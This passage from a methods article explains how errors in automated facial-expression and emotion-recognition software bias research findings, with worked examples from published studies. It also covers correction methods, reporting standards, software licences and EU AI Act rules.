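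$$b \times \frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

When the two variances are equal, the estimate is half the true slope, however large the sample.

A noisy score also makes a poor control variable. Suppose people trust female speakers more than male speakers only because women smile more. Women smile one point more on average, and each point of smiling adds one point of trust. If 40% of the variance in smile scores within each sex is random error, a regression that controls for the scores will still show women receiving 0.4 points more trust than men who smile equally, although the true difference is zero.

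Yes-or-no scores behave differently, because even random mistakes shrink a difference between groups. Let $p$ be the true share of clips that show an expression, $s$ the program's recall and $f$ its false-alarm rate. The share it reports is

$$q = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If the tool's recall $s$ and false alarm rate $f$ are the same in both groups, the reported difference is the true difference multiplied by $s - f$. With a recall of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5%, a true difference of 10 percentage points would be reported as 6.5.

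### Errors that create a difference

In the next example, two groups show anger equally often and the program detects 70% of it in both, but it gives more false alarms in group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Clips that show anger | 20% | 20% |
| Recall | 70% | 70% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 12% |
| Correct reports of anger, share of all clips | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| False reports of anger, share of all clips | 4.0% | 9.6% |
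| All reports of anger | 18.0% | 23.6% |

Group B appears angrier by 5.6 points. A larger sample doesn't help, as the expected results for three sample sizes show.

| Clips per group | Reported difference, with 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6 points (−5.6 to 16.8) | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 5.6 points (2.1 to 9.1) | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 5.6 points (4.5 to 6.7) | below 0.000001 |

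The true difference is zero, and only the smallest study has an interval that includes it.

The same error rates can reverse a real difference. If group A showed anger in 20% of clips and group B in only 15%, the program would report 18.0% for group A and 20.7% for group B. The two groups would look equal only if group B's true share were about 10%.

*Unmasking LAION-5B* reports that men are overrepresented among angry faces in a huge image collection. This claim concerns perceived emotion and relies on one network's labels, and the sample is large enough for errors in those labels to matter. The paper measures the association with Ducher's Z, which is 0 when there is no association and 1 when it is as strong as possible. For men and anger, Z is 0.42, with a confidence interval of 0.40 to 0.43. If 60% of all the faces are male, this means that about 77% of the faces labelled angry are male.

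The narrow interval comes from drawing 1,000 random resamples of the 79,902 faces and recalculating Z each time. A face that the network wrongly labels "angry" keeps that label in every resample, so the interval reflects chance variation in which faces were sampled but not errors in the labels. Those errors could explain the result. Suppose 3% of men and 3% of women look angry, and the network correctly labels 60% of those faces. If it also labels as "angry" 1% of the women and 4.5% of the men who don't look angry, Z would be 0.42 despite there being no real difference. The researchers had no human labels for these faces, and they acknowledge that they can't separate bias in the collection from bias in the tools without human labeling or self-report.

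### Populist politicians

Political scientists have used the same kind of labels to compare leaders. *The Face of Populism* (Major and Tomašević, 2023) analyzed 220 YouTube videos of 44 politicians from 15 countries with fer, a free Python library whose emotion network, like DeepFace's, was trained on FER-2013. For each video, Major and Tomašević scored 300 frames and averaged the combined share of anger, fear, disgust and sadness. The average score was 0.616 for populists and 0.500 for other leaders, and they concluded that populists express more negative emotion. They also found fewer neutral expressions among populists, but this is largely the same finding, because the negative and neutral scores together make up 89% of a fixed total.

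This conclusion requires a valid measure of perceived emotion, since voters respond to what they see. Unlike many users of these tools, Major and Tomašević checked the scores on their own material. Five people labeled 514 randomly chosen frames as positive, neutral or negative. The next table compares the majority's label with the program's for frames in which both found a clearly visible face.

| Human label | Program: positive | Program: neutral | Program: negative |
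|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| Neutral | 13% | 60% | 27% |
| Negative | 18% | 20% | 62% |

These figures are hard to reconcile with the main result. The program recognized 62% of the negative frames, so it should report negative emotion in about 62% of frames for a politician who always looks negative. Yet negative emotions made up at least half the score in 66.7% of the populists' frames. Chance could explain the five-point gap, but only if the populists looked negative almost constantly. It seems more likely that the program's error rates vary from leader to leader. The check pooled populists with everyone else, so it can't show whether they do.

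Major and Tomašević argue that averaging 300 frames protects the result from misclassified frames. It does protect against random mistakes, but if the program reads a politician's resting face as angry, it will probably do so in most of the 300 frames and in that politician's other videos too. The number of independent errors is therefore closer to 44, the number of leaders, than to the 203 videos in the main analysis. If each leader has $m$ videos whose scores correlate at $\rho$, the test statistic should shrink to roughly

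$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\,\rho}}$$

The published $t$ of 4.69 would fall to 2.4 if there are 4.6 videos per leader and the correlation between videos of the same leader is 0.8, which is only a guess. That is still significant, but much weaker evidence than the published p-value of 0.000005 suggests.

### Two chairs of the Federal Reserve

A face-swapping experiment shows how much a score can depend on whose face it is. In *Strategic Control of Facial Expressions by the Fed Chair*, Ng (2024) used DeepFace to score one frame every two seconds from 46 press conferences by Ben Bernanke, Janet Yellen and Jerome Powell. Ng also made deepfakes that replaced one chair's face with another's while trying to preserve the expression. DeepFace scored one frame of Yellen as 58% sad, 22% afraid and 0.7% angry. With Powell's face in place of hers, it scored the frame as 99.96% angry.

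Ng takes this as support for the idea that investors interpret the same expression differently on different chairs. But only DeepFace scored the expressions in this test. Either the deepfake preserved the expression and the result is a severe failure of measurement invariance in the software, or it didn't and the two frames aren't comparable. People would have to rate both versions to show which explanation is right and whether human observers see any difference.

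To allow for differences between faces, Ng divided each chair's negative score by that chair's average over all press conferences. This would work if the software's errors multiplied all of a chair's scores by the same amount, but false alarms add to the scores. Suppose one chair averages 20 and another 60 because DeepFace scores the second chair's resting face as angry. A scowl that adds 20 points to each would double the first chair's score but raise the second's by only a third. If a face already scores 99.96%, a scowl can barely raise the score at all.

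Ng's claim about investors also requires the scores to measure perceived emotion, but Ng's manual check only confirmed that a reference frame showed the chair. The market results are weak too. The main regressions use the size of each price change, regardless of direction, as the outcome, so a negative coefficient means a calmer market. Ng describes negative expressions as causing volatility, but of the three estimates out of nine that are significant at the 5% level, those for US stocks and the VIX (an index of expected volatility) are negative, and only the one for the yen is positive.

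The second main finding is that negative expressions become more common the longer a chair serves. Ng concludes that the chairs don't control their faces strategically, but this conclusion depends on the error rate staying constant for years. A gradual change in lighting, camera or video quality could produce the same trend, and Ng mentions that different video resolutions may give different readings.

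### Emotions during creative work

Problems can also arise with AU scores, not just emotion labels. In *Creative problem solving and facial expressions*, Kumar, Roy and colleagues (2022) used OpenFace's AU scores to study what people feel while they work on creative or routine tasks. Sixty-four students worked for half an hour wearing a head-mounted camera, which kept the face well lit and in frontal view. Afterwards they watched the recording and described their thoughts, and the researchers used these accounts to divide the session into stages, such as "refinement" or "block" (being stuck).

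Kumar and colleagues assigned a set of facial action units to each of seven emotions and trained a classifier to predict from each set which stage a frame came from. They treated high accuracy as evidence that people felt the corresponding emotion at that stage. The table shows the accuracy for two stages in the creative-task group.

| Emotion | AUs | Block | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 4, 5, 7, 23 | 96% | 53% |
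| Fear | 1, 4, 5 | 95% | 49% |
| Sadness | 1, 4, 15 | 95% | 43% |
| Disgust | 4, 7, 9, 10, 17, 20 | 97% | 34% |
| Happiness | 6, 12 | 46% | 86% |
| Pride | 6, 7, 12 | 44% | 82% |
| Stress | 1, 6, 12, 15 | 58% | 77% |

Kumar and colleagues concluded that negative emotions dominate when people are stuck, and that refinement brings a mixture of happiness, pride and stress. But high accuracy shows only that the AUs differed between stages. A classifier could recognize the "block" stage just as well if people's brows moved less than usual when they were stuck.

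The seven emotions may also be closer to two measurements than seven, because the first four all include AU4, the lowered brow, and the last three all include AUs 6 and 12, the movements of a smile. A difference in smiling could therefore raise the accuracy for happiness, pride and stress together, even if no one felt a mixture of emotions.

The figures for "block" also come from very little video. The creative group had 2,947 usable frames at this stage, which at 25 frames a second is about two minutes for all 33 people combined. Kumar and colleagues used 80% of the frames for training and 20% for testing, and their description suggests that they divided frames rather than people. If so, many test frames were a fraction of a second away from a training frame of the same face, and the classifier could do well by recognizing a few people's faces at particular moments.

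The conclusion concerns felt emotion, the hardest of the three targets, and the study didn't validate the facial scores against ratings of emotion or human AU coding. The good agreement it reports between two coders (a kappa of 0.82) is for classifying the stages of work. Kumar and colleagues also discarded frames in which OpenFace's confidence was below 95%, but this confidence measures how well the program tracked the face, not how accurate its AU scores are. The participants' own accounts are better evidence. Several described being stuck as irritating or sad, which would support the same conclusion without facial scores.

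### Blood pressure and posed expressions

A study of blood pressure was less exposed to such errors because its main results came from a human coder. Bhowmick, Shukla and Pandey (2025), in *From recognition to expression*, asked 74 adults to photograph themselves posing six emotions and a neutral face. Shukla, a certified FACS coder, scored the AUs and judged which emotion each photograph showed, without knowing which one the person had tried to pose. People with high blood pressure were less often successful at posing some emotions. For sadness, the success rate was 88% among people with normal blood pressure, 67% among those with slightly raised blood pressure and 20% among those with high blood pressure.

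The conclusion is about the ability to produce facial movements, so AU coding is the right measure. The researchers used OpenFace only for comparison, and its scores for neutral faces suggest what could have happened if they had relied on it. The table gives the average strength of the movements each method found, on a scale from 0 to 5.

| Neutral faces | Normal | Slightly raised | High |
|---|---|---|---|
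| Human coder | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| OpenFace | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.38 |

OpenFace's scores suggest that resting faces become stiller as blood pressure rises. The human coder found no such trend. The differences between groups weren't statistically significant, but if OpenFace's errors follow this pattern, a large enough study would find a significant effect of blood pressure on the resting face even if there were none.

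OpenFace also agreed less with the coder about people with high blood pressure. For disgust, agreement was 84% for people with normal blood pressure and 70% for those with high blood pressure. Bhowmick and colleagues attribute this to weaker or more ambiguous expressions. Age could also explain it, because the people with high blood pressure were 40 on average and those with normal blood pressure were 24. The groups are also tiny because the comparison includes only successful poses, and only four people with high blood pressure posed sadness successfully. Because the study used one human coder, there is also no way to tell how much of the disagreement came from the coder.

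*More than just smiling*, a study of positive emotions, compared the commercial program FaceReader with manual FACS codes of the study's own recordings and kept only AUs with an F1 of at least 0.65. Of the 25 planned AUs, 10 passed. Without this check, the analysis would have included the other 15, which fell short of the researchers' own standard.

### Choices that change the result

The size of an effect depends on how researchers summarize the scores, even when the program and the videos stay the same. Major and Tomašević reported three summaries of their data and repeated the analysis with every 50th frame of each video instead of 300 evenly spaced frames.

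| Measure of negative emotion | Other leaders | Populists | Gap | Gap with every 50th frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.500 | 0.616 | 0.116 | 0.091 |
| Share of frames with a score of at least 0.5 | 46.1% | 66.7% | 20.6 points | 15.6 points |
| Share of videos in which it dominates | 45.8% | 73.8% | 28.0 points | – |

The gap is 12 points before researchers apply a cut-off and 28 points after, and either figure would be accurate to report. The cut-off widens the gap because many scores lie close to 0.5, so a modest shift in the average moves many frames and videos across it.

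Changing the frames reduced the first gap by about a fifth. The gap remained significant in the published test, but that test treats videos of the same leader as independent. If the correlation is 0.8, as assumed earlier, $t$ would be 2.4 for the original frames and 1.9 for the alternative ones. The usual threshold with 44 leaders is about 2.0, so the choice of frames could decide whether the result counts as significant.

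Researchers also have to decide which labels count as negative. Major and Tomašević include sadness, but Ng doesn't. In the frame of Yellen, the negative emotions total 81% with sadness and 23% without it. With Powell's face, they total almost 100% either way. The face swap therefore raises the negative score slightly if sadness is included, but more than quadruples it if sadness is left out.

A study might choose among three face detectors, two thresholds, three ways of averaging and two software versions, which gives 36 possible analyses. If there were no real effect and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be

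$$1 - 0.95^{36} = 84\%$$

Analyses of the same videos are strongly related, so the chance of at least one false positive is lower than it would be if they were independent, but it is still above 5%. Ng openly describes one such choice of analysis, in which the regressions gave no meaningful results with ordinary price changes and the published ones use absolute changes.

The program's name doesn't always tell readers which analysis was run. Ng gives the version of DeepFace (0.0.91) but names an identity-recognition model, VGG-Face, instead of the emotion network. In the new toolkit from Wu and colleagues, most functions come with at least four models of different sizes. If a user switches on several functions at once, the toolkit also adjusts the predictions of one using those of another. Two laboratories using the same video, version and model could therefore get different AU scores if only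 one also requested emotion labels. The adjustment can also produce part of the correlation between two outputs, such as AUs and pain.

### One dataset, several programs

Researchers seldom rerun a whole study with several programs to see whether the conclusions hold. Hsu and Sato did so in an electromyography study in which women watched a model smile or frown. FaceReader, Py-Feat and OpenFace all supported the study's main conclusion, but a researcher using only OpenFace would have missed one real difference and reported another that the muscle recordings didn't confirm.

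OpenFace's AU12 score stayed at zero in 45% of the trials. According to Hsu and Sato, the model smiled in exactly half of these trials and frowned in the other half. Zeros spread this evenly can hide a difference between responses to smiles and frowns but are unlikely to create one. If the affected trials were otherwise typical, the zeros would shrink the average difference by about 45%. If most of the zeros had occurred when the model frowned, OpenFace could have shown mimicry of smiles even if the participants' faces had responded equally to both.

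Facial scores and self-reports can also lead to different conclusions about the same material. *Evaluation of film stimuli for the assessment of social-emotional processing* used factor analysis to group film clips that produced similar responses. The neutral clips spread across all the groups with FaceReader's scores but not with mood ratings, possibly because FaceReader tends to score neutral faces as showing negative emotion. However, the sample was small and most participants filmed themselves at home, so poor video could also be responsible. If the software does have this tendency, a study that uses neutral clips as its baseline would underestimate how strongly people react to unpleasant ones.

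## How can researchers check, correct and report the scores?

Researchers can measure most of these errors by having people label a random sample of the study's own video, and can then use the labels to correct the results. The labels can't make up for measuring the wrong thing or filming it badly, so researchers have to decide what to measure and how to film it before they start recording.

### Choosing a target and piloting the recording

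Researchers should first decide what the scores are meant to measure, because that determines who can supply the ground truth. FACS coders can supply it for facial movements, raters who resemble the intended audience can supply it for perceived emotion, and the participants themselves can supply it for felt emotion.

When a study only needs to measure facial movements, action units (AUs) are the better choice, because researchers then don't have to show how those movements relate to feelings. EU law also treats counting smiles differently from inferring happiness.

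A pilot with a few people can reveal problems that statistics cannot fix later. Each person should sit at rest, talk and make the relevant movements in front of the camera that the study will use. Researchers can then check how often the program loses the face and what scores it gives a resting face. If the AU4 score rises whenever someone reads aloud or puts on glasses, changing the task or moving a lamp takes less work than correcting thousands of clips. The pilot should include people from every group that the study compares. If the study has two conditions, filming the same resting faces in both will show how much the setup alone changes the scores.

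### Labeling a random sample

Coders should label clips drawn at random from the final recordings, because clips chosen for clarity make the program look more accurate than it is. The sample should include clips in which the program found no face, since a person can often still see the expression. Coders shouldn't know the program's score or the clip's experimental condition. A second coder should label some of the same clips to show how much people disagree.

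Each group needs its own sample. If 10% of the clips show people over 65, a simple random sample of 500 clips will contain only about 50 clips of people in that age group.

For a rare expression, researchers can label a larger share of the clips in which the program reports it, as long as they weight the clips afterwards. For example, if a program reports anger in 1,800 of 10,000 clips, and coders label 100 of those and 100 of the rest, each labeled clip represents 18 clips in the first group and 82 in the second.

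| | Program reports anger | Program reports none |
|---|---|---|
| All clips | 1,800 | 8,200 |
| Labeled clips | 100 | 100 |
| Labeled clips in which coders see anger | 78 | 7 |
| Number of clips each labeled clip represents | 18 | 82 |

Recall appears to be 78/85, or 92%, without weights, but is (78 × 18)/(78 × 18 + 7 × 82), or 71%, with them. The weights also lower the false-alarm rate from 19% to 5%. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses software to find pregnant women in police reports of car crashes, weights its labeled reports this way.

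### How many clips to label

Suppose coders find no anger in a set of clips, but the program reports it in 5% of them. The table shows the 95% confidence interval for this false-alarm rate, calculated with Wilson's method, which works well for small percentages.

| Clips without anger | False alarms | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2 | 1.4% to 16.5% |
| 100 | 5 | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.3% to 7.6% |
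| 1,600 | 80 | 4.0% to 6.2% |

With 100 clips, the true false-alarm rate could easily be twice the estimate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-alarm rates of 5% and 12%, a study needs about 245 clips without anger in each group. If anger appears in a fifth of clips, researchers would need to label about 306 clips per group to get that many.

These figures assume that the clips are independent, but clips of the same person are not. If a program's errors on two clips of one person correlate at 0.3, 500 clips from 100 people give about as much information as 227 independent clips, and 500 clips from ten people give only as much as about 32. It is therefore better to label a few clips from each of many people.

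Coding is slow but feasible on this scale. Cheong and colleagues give a rate of one hour per minute of video for full FACS coding. At that rate, a thousand three-second clips, or 50 minutes of video, would take about 50 hours.

For intensity scores, researchers can test measurement invariance with a regression on the labeled clips:

$$\text{score} = a + b\,(\text{human grade}) + c\,(\text{group}) + d\,(\text{human grade} \times \text{group})$$

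If $c$ isn't zero, the program adds a constant to one group's scores. If $d$ isn't zero, it responds more strongly to the same movement in one group than in the other. Researchers should report the intervals for $c$ and $d$, because a small sample can give a nonsignificant result even when the bias is large. Noise in the human grades can also produce a false $c$ when one group really moves more, which is another reason to use two coders.

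### Correcting a rate

The share of clips in which a program reports an expression, $q$, depends on the true share $p$, the recall (hit rate) $s$ and the false-alarm rate $f$. Solving the earlier formula for $p$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

$$p = \frac{q - f}{s - f}$$

In the earlier example, the program reported anger in 18.0% of group A's clips and 23.6% of group B's. Its recall was 70% for both, but its false-alarm rates were 5% and 12%. The corrected rates are

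$$\frac{0.180 - 0.05}{0.70 - 0.05} = 0.20 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.236 - 0.12}{0.70 - 0.12} = 0.20$$

and the false difference disappears. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the formula separately within each group unless there is good reason to think that the error rates are the same. Using the average false-alarm rate of 8.5% for both groups would give 15.4% and 24.6%, so the "correction" would increase the false difference from 5.6 points to 9.1.

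The corrected rates are less precise, because the error rates are estimates too. If coders label $m$ clips with the expression and $r$ without it, and the program scores $n$ clips, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{q(1-q)}{n} + \frac{p^2\,s(1-s)}{m} + \frac{(1-p)^2 f(1-f)}{r}\right]$$

With 10,000 clips in each group, and labels for 100 angry clips and 400 others, the intervals become several times wider.

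| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Program's rate | 18.0% (17.2 to 18.8) | 23.6% (22.8 to 24.4) |
| Corrected rate | 20.0% (16.0 to 24.0) | 20.0% (14.4 to 25.6) |

Scoring more clips would barely narrow the corrected intervals, because most of the uncertainty now comes from the labels. Neither of the narrow intervals in the first row contains the true rate of 20%.

A small validation sample can make the corrected estimate very imprecise. In an example from Edwards and colleagues, a rapid HIV test was positive for 5.3% of 225 pregnant women. The corrected estimate was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The error was this large mainly because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV. The usual confidence interval is also unreliable in such cases, and *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes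 that the one Rogan and Gladen proposed performs poorly. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use an adjusted version that adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each validation count.

The formula is unreliable when $s$ and $f$ are nearly equal, because the program's reports then carry almost no information. It is also unreliable for rare expressions. If anger appears in 1% of clips and the false-alarm rate is 5%, the program will report anger in 5.65% of them. A researcher who estimated the false-alarm rate at 6% would get a corrected rate below zero. *Counting the Uncounted* avoids this problem by applying the correction only to reports selected by a first search, 78% of which were real cases. A facial expression study could also limit its analysis to moments when the expression is likely, such as the seconds after a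 joke.

Researchers can use a cluster bootstrap to account for having several clips per person. They draw people at random with replacement, keep all of each person's clips and redo the whole correction, repeating these steps thousands of times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this with 82 scientific papers in place of people, but simulates the error rates as if every labeled item were independent. With faces, it is safer to resample the people in the labeled set as well.

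### Combining human labels with machine scores

If the 500 labeled clips in each group are a random sample of the study's own video, researchers could compare the human labels without using the program. In the running example, that gives a more precise answer than the correction formula.

| Method | Estimated difference between groups | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 5.6 points | ±1.1 |
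| Correction formula | 0 | ±6.8 |
| Human labels alone | 0 | ±5.0 |
| Human labels and program combined (PPI++) | 0 | ±4.0 |

The formula uses the labeled clips only to estimate the program's error rates and ignores how common anger is in them. It is more useful when the labels come from another study with similar people and equipment. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased when the expression is more common in one dataset than in the other, as long as the error rates are the same in both. Other methods can be biased when the expression's frequency differs between datasets.

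The method in the last row of the table builds on *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which starts from the program's average over many unlabeled clips and adds its average error on the labeled ones:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (Y_i - f_i)$$

Here $f$ is the program's score, $Y$ the human label, $N$ the number of unlabeled clips and $n$ the number of labeled ones. Suppose coders find anger in 21.0% of group B's labeled clips and the program reports it in 24.4% of them, which is 3.4 points too high. The program reports anger in 23.6% of the unlabeled clips, so the estimate is 23.6 − 3.4 = 20.2%. The program's higher rate in the labeled clips shows that this sample, by chance, contained slightly too many angry-looking clips, and the estimate adjusts for this.

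*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight to the program's scores based on how well they predict the human labels. If they predict nothing, the weight falls to about zero and only the human labels count. As a rule of thumb for planning, *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) states that when unlabeled clips are plentiful, using the program reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about $R^2$, the squared correlation between scores and labels. In the example, $R^2$ is 0.46 for group A and 0.30 for group B, so 500 labels combined with the scores give about the same precision as 920 and 710 labels alone. When a program detects a movement barely better than chance, as OpenFace does with frowns in conversation, using it saves almost no human coding.

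Design-based supervised learning extends the idea to regressions with several explanatory variables. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, developed it for text, but it works the same way for clips. Researchers train a model on the labeled clips to predict the human label from the program's scores and other information. They then give every clip a new outcome:

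$$\tilde{Y}_i = \hat{g}_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}\,(Y_i - \hat{g}_i)$$

Here $\hat{g}_i$ is the prediction, $R_i$ is 1 for a labeled clip and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the probability that the clip was chosen for labeling. If coders label 5% of clips, each labeled clip's prediction error is multiplied by 20 to represent the unlabeled clips. If the prediction for a labeled clip is 0.3 and the coder sees anger, the clip's outcome is 14.3. That value makes no sense for a single clip, but the outcomes are right on average, even if the program is heavily biased against one group. To avoid testing the model on its own training data, researchers split the clips into parts and predict each part with a model trained on the others.

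Egami and colleagues show why even an accurate program's labels need correction. In a simulation with labels that were 90% accurate, 95% confidence intervals from an uncorrected regression contained the true value only 40% of the time. On a dataset of texts labeled with six emotions, intervals from uncorrected machine labels contained the true value 67% of the time. With 100 human labels, the new method raised this to 94%. Its typical error was 3.2 percentage points, compared with 3.7 for human labels alone and 2.9 for uncorrected machine labels. The uncorrected estimates were slightly closer to the truth on average here, but their intervals greatly understated their uncertainty.

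Both methods depend on how researchers choose which clips to have labeled. For design-based supervised learning, every clip must have a known, nonzero chance of being labeled, so researchers can't label only the clips that are easiest to code. The human labels must also be accurate, because both methods move the result towards them. If coders see more happiness in women's smiles, the corrected result will include that bias.

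Egami and colleagues' method applies only when the expression is the outcome. If smiling is the predictor, as in a study of whether it predicts votes, researchers can instead correct the weakened slope of a simple regression by dividing it by the share of the score's variance that reflects real smiling. This works only if the errors in the score are random and unrelated to the votes.

### Within-person comparisons, missing frames and alternative analyses

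Comparing each person only with themselves removes any constant error in reading their face, such as a higher AU4 score for someone whose brows sit low. According to Chen and colleagues, how far the program reduces the number of human labels needed then depends on how strongly changes in its score correlate with changes in the human grade. This correlation can be high even if the program is poor at comparing different people.

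However, the error must stay constant across both conditions, so researchers should keep the lighting, camera position and amount of talking the same and randomize the order of the conditions. It also helps to film each person's neutral face for at least ten seconds as a baseline. Users of OpenFace's automatic correction should process both conditions as one file, or switch the correction off and subtract the filmed baseline themselves.

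Researchers should report missing frames separately for each group and condition, and check how much they could change the result. For example, counting the nine pictures that Li and colleagues left out as errors would lower DeepFace's accuracy on Taiwanese faces from 76.5% to 75.0%. In the earlier example of people laughing at a comedy, the program lost 15% of the frames and found smiles in 33% of the rest. The true share of frames with smiles could be anywhere from 28%, if nobody smiled in the missing frames, to 43%, if everyone did. Labeling a random sample of the missing frames would narrow that range. In prediction-powered inference, researchers can score every missing frame as zero and use the human labels to correct the average.

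A result should also hold under reasonable changes to the analysis, such as a different threshold or program. Researchers should choose the main analysis before seeing the results and report the alternatives alongside it. If they use labeled clips to pick a threshold, they need different labeled clips to estimate the error rates, or the estimates will be too low. Agreement between two programs is only weak support for a result, because several programs were trained on the same datasets and may share the same biases.

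### What a methods section should state

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives reporting advice for studies that use AI models to grade text, and much of it also applies to facial scores. It recommends stating whether results are raw or corrected, how the researchers drew the labeled sample, and which sources of random variation the confidence intervals cover. The table adds details specific to faces.

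| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Target | movement, perceived emotion or felt emotion, and the score used for it |
| Software | program, version, face detector, model file and any changed settings |
| Video | resolution, frame rate, lighting, camera angle, and length of each file |
| Missing frames | share in each group and condition, and the rule for excluding people |
| Labeled sample | sampling method, clips and people per group, coders' training and agreement |
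| Errors | recall and false-alarm rate for each group, with intervals |
| Results | raw and corrected estimates, and the correction method |
| Alternatives | other thresholds, summaries and programs tried |

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also recommends reporting the difference $s - f$ for each system compared. In the example, the difference is 0.65 for group A and 0.58 for group B, so the two groups need separate corrections. Groups with the same difference can also need separate corrections, because different rates can produce the same result. For example, a recall of 77% and a false-alarm rate of 12% would also give 0.65.

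### Licenses and the EU AI Act

Some programs that are free to download restrict commercial use. OpenFace 2.0's license covers academic and other noncommercial research, and companies have to buy a commercial license. DeepFace's own code has the permissive MIT license, but some of the models it can load come from other groups and have their own terms. A laboratory doing paid work for a company should therefore check the licenses of both the program and each model.

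Researchers in the European Union also have to consider the AI Act, which defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, including facial images. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* explains that the definition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. It also excludes detecting a smile or a frown, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion. Counting smiles with OpenFace should therefore fall outside the definition, but converting AU6 and AU12 into a happiness score would probably fall within it. DeepFace returns emotion labels directly, so its users would find it harder to argue that they only measure expressions.

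The EU's AI Act bans systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines extend it to hiring and admissions. The Commission also interprets the exceptions narrowly, so an employer can't use the medical one to monitor staff for stress or burnout. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

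Emotion recognition elsewhere is legal but counts as high-risk. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, explains that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for such systems to 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* says organizations must tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, even if they analyze the recordings only afterwards. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* adds that informing people doesn't make a banned use legal.

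The EU AI Act partly exempts scientific research. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* quotes an exclusion for systems "specifically developed and put into service for the sole purpose of scientific research". A network that a laboratory trains for its own experiment fits this description well, but DeepFace fits it less well because it is a general library that companies can also use. Another exclusion covers research on AI systems before they reach the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. In the Commission's example, a city that tries out face recognition on volunteers at a carnival must still follow the rules. A separate exclusion for open-source software doesn't cover banned or high-risk systems or remove the duty to inform people.

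The exemption is therefore easiest to claim for a laboratory experiment with volunteers, and harder for a study that scores students' emotions during their actual lectures, especially if teachers see the results. If the exemption doesn't cover their software, researchers who analyze existing videos, such as speeches on YouTube, may have to inform the people in them, whom they have never met. These researchers should get legal advice before collecting data, since the guidelines don't discuss such cases in their account of the research exclusions.

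Data protection law applies even to exempt research, and checking error rates by race or health means collecting sensitive information about participants. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the 2026 amendment widened the legal basis for processing some sensitive data to detect bias, but this may not cover a university's study. A consent form should state that software will score participants' faces, what researchers will infer from the scores, who will see the video and how long researchers will keep it. Participants also need to know, before they agree to be filmed, if researchers plan to send the video to a company's online model.
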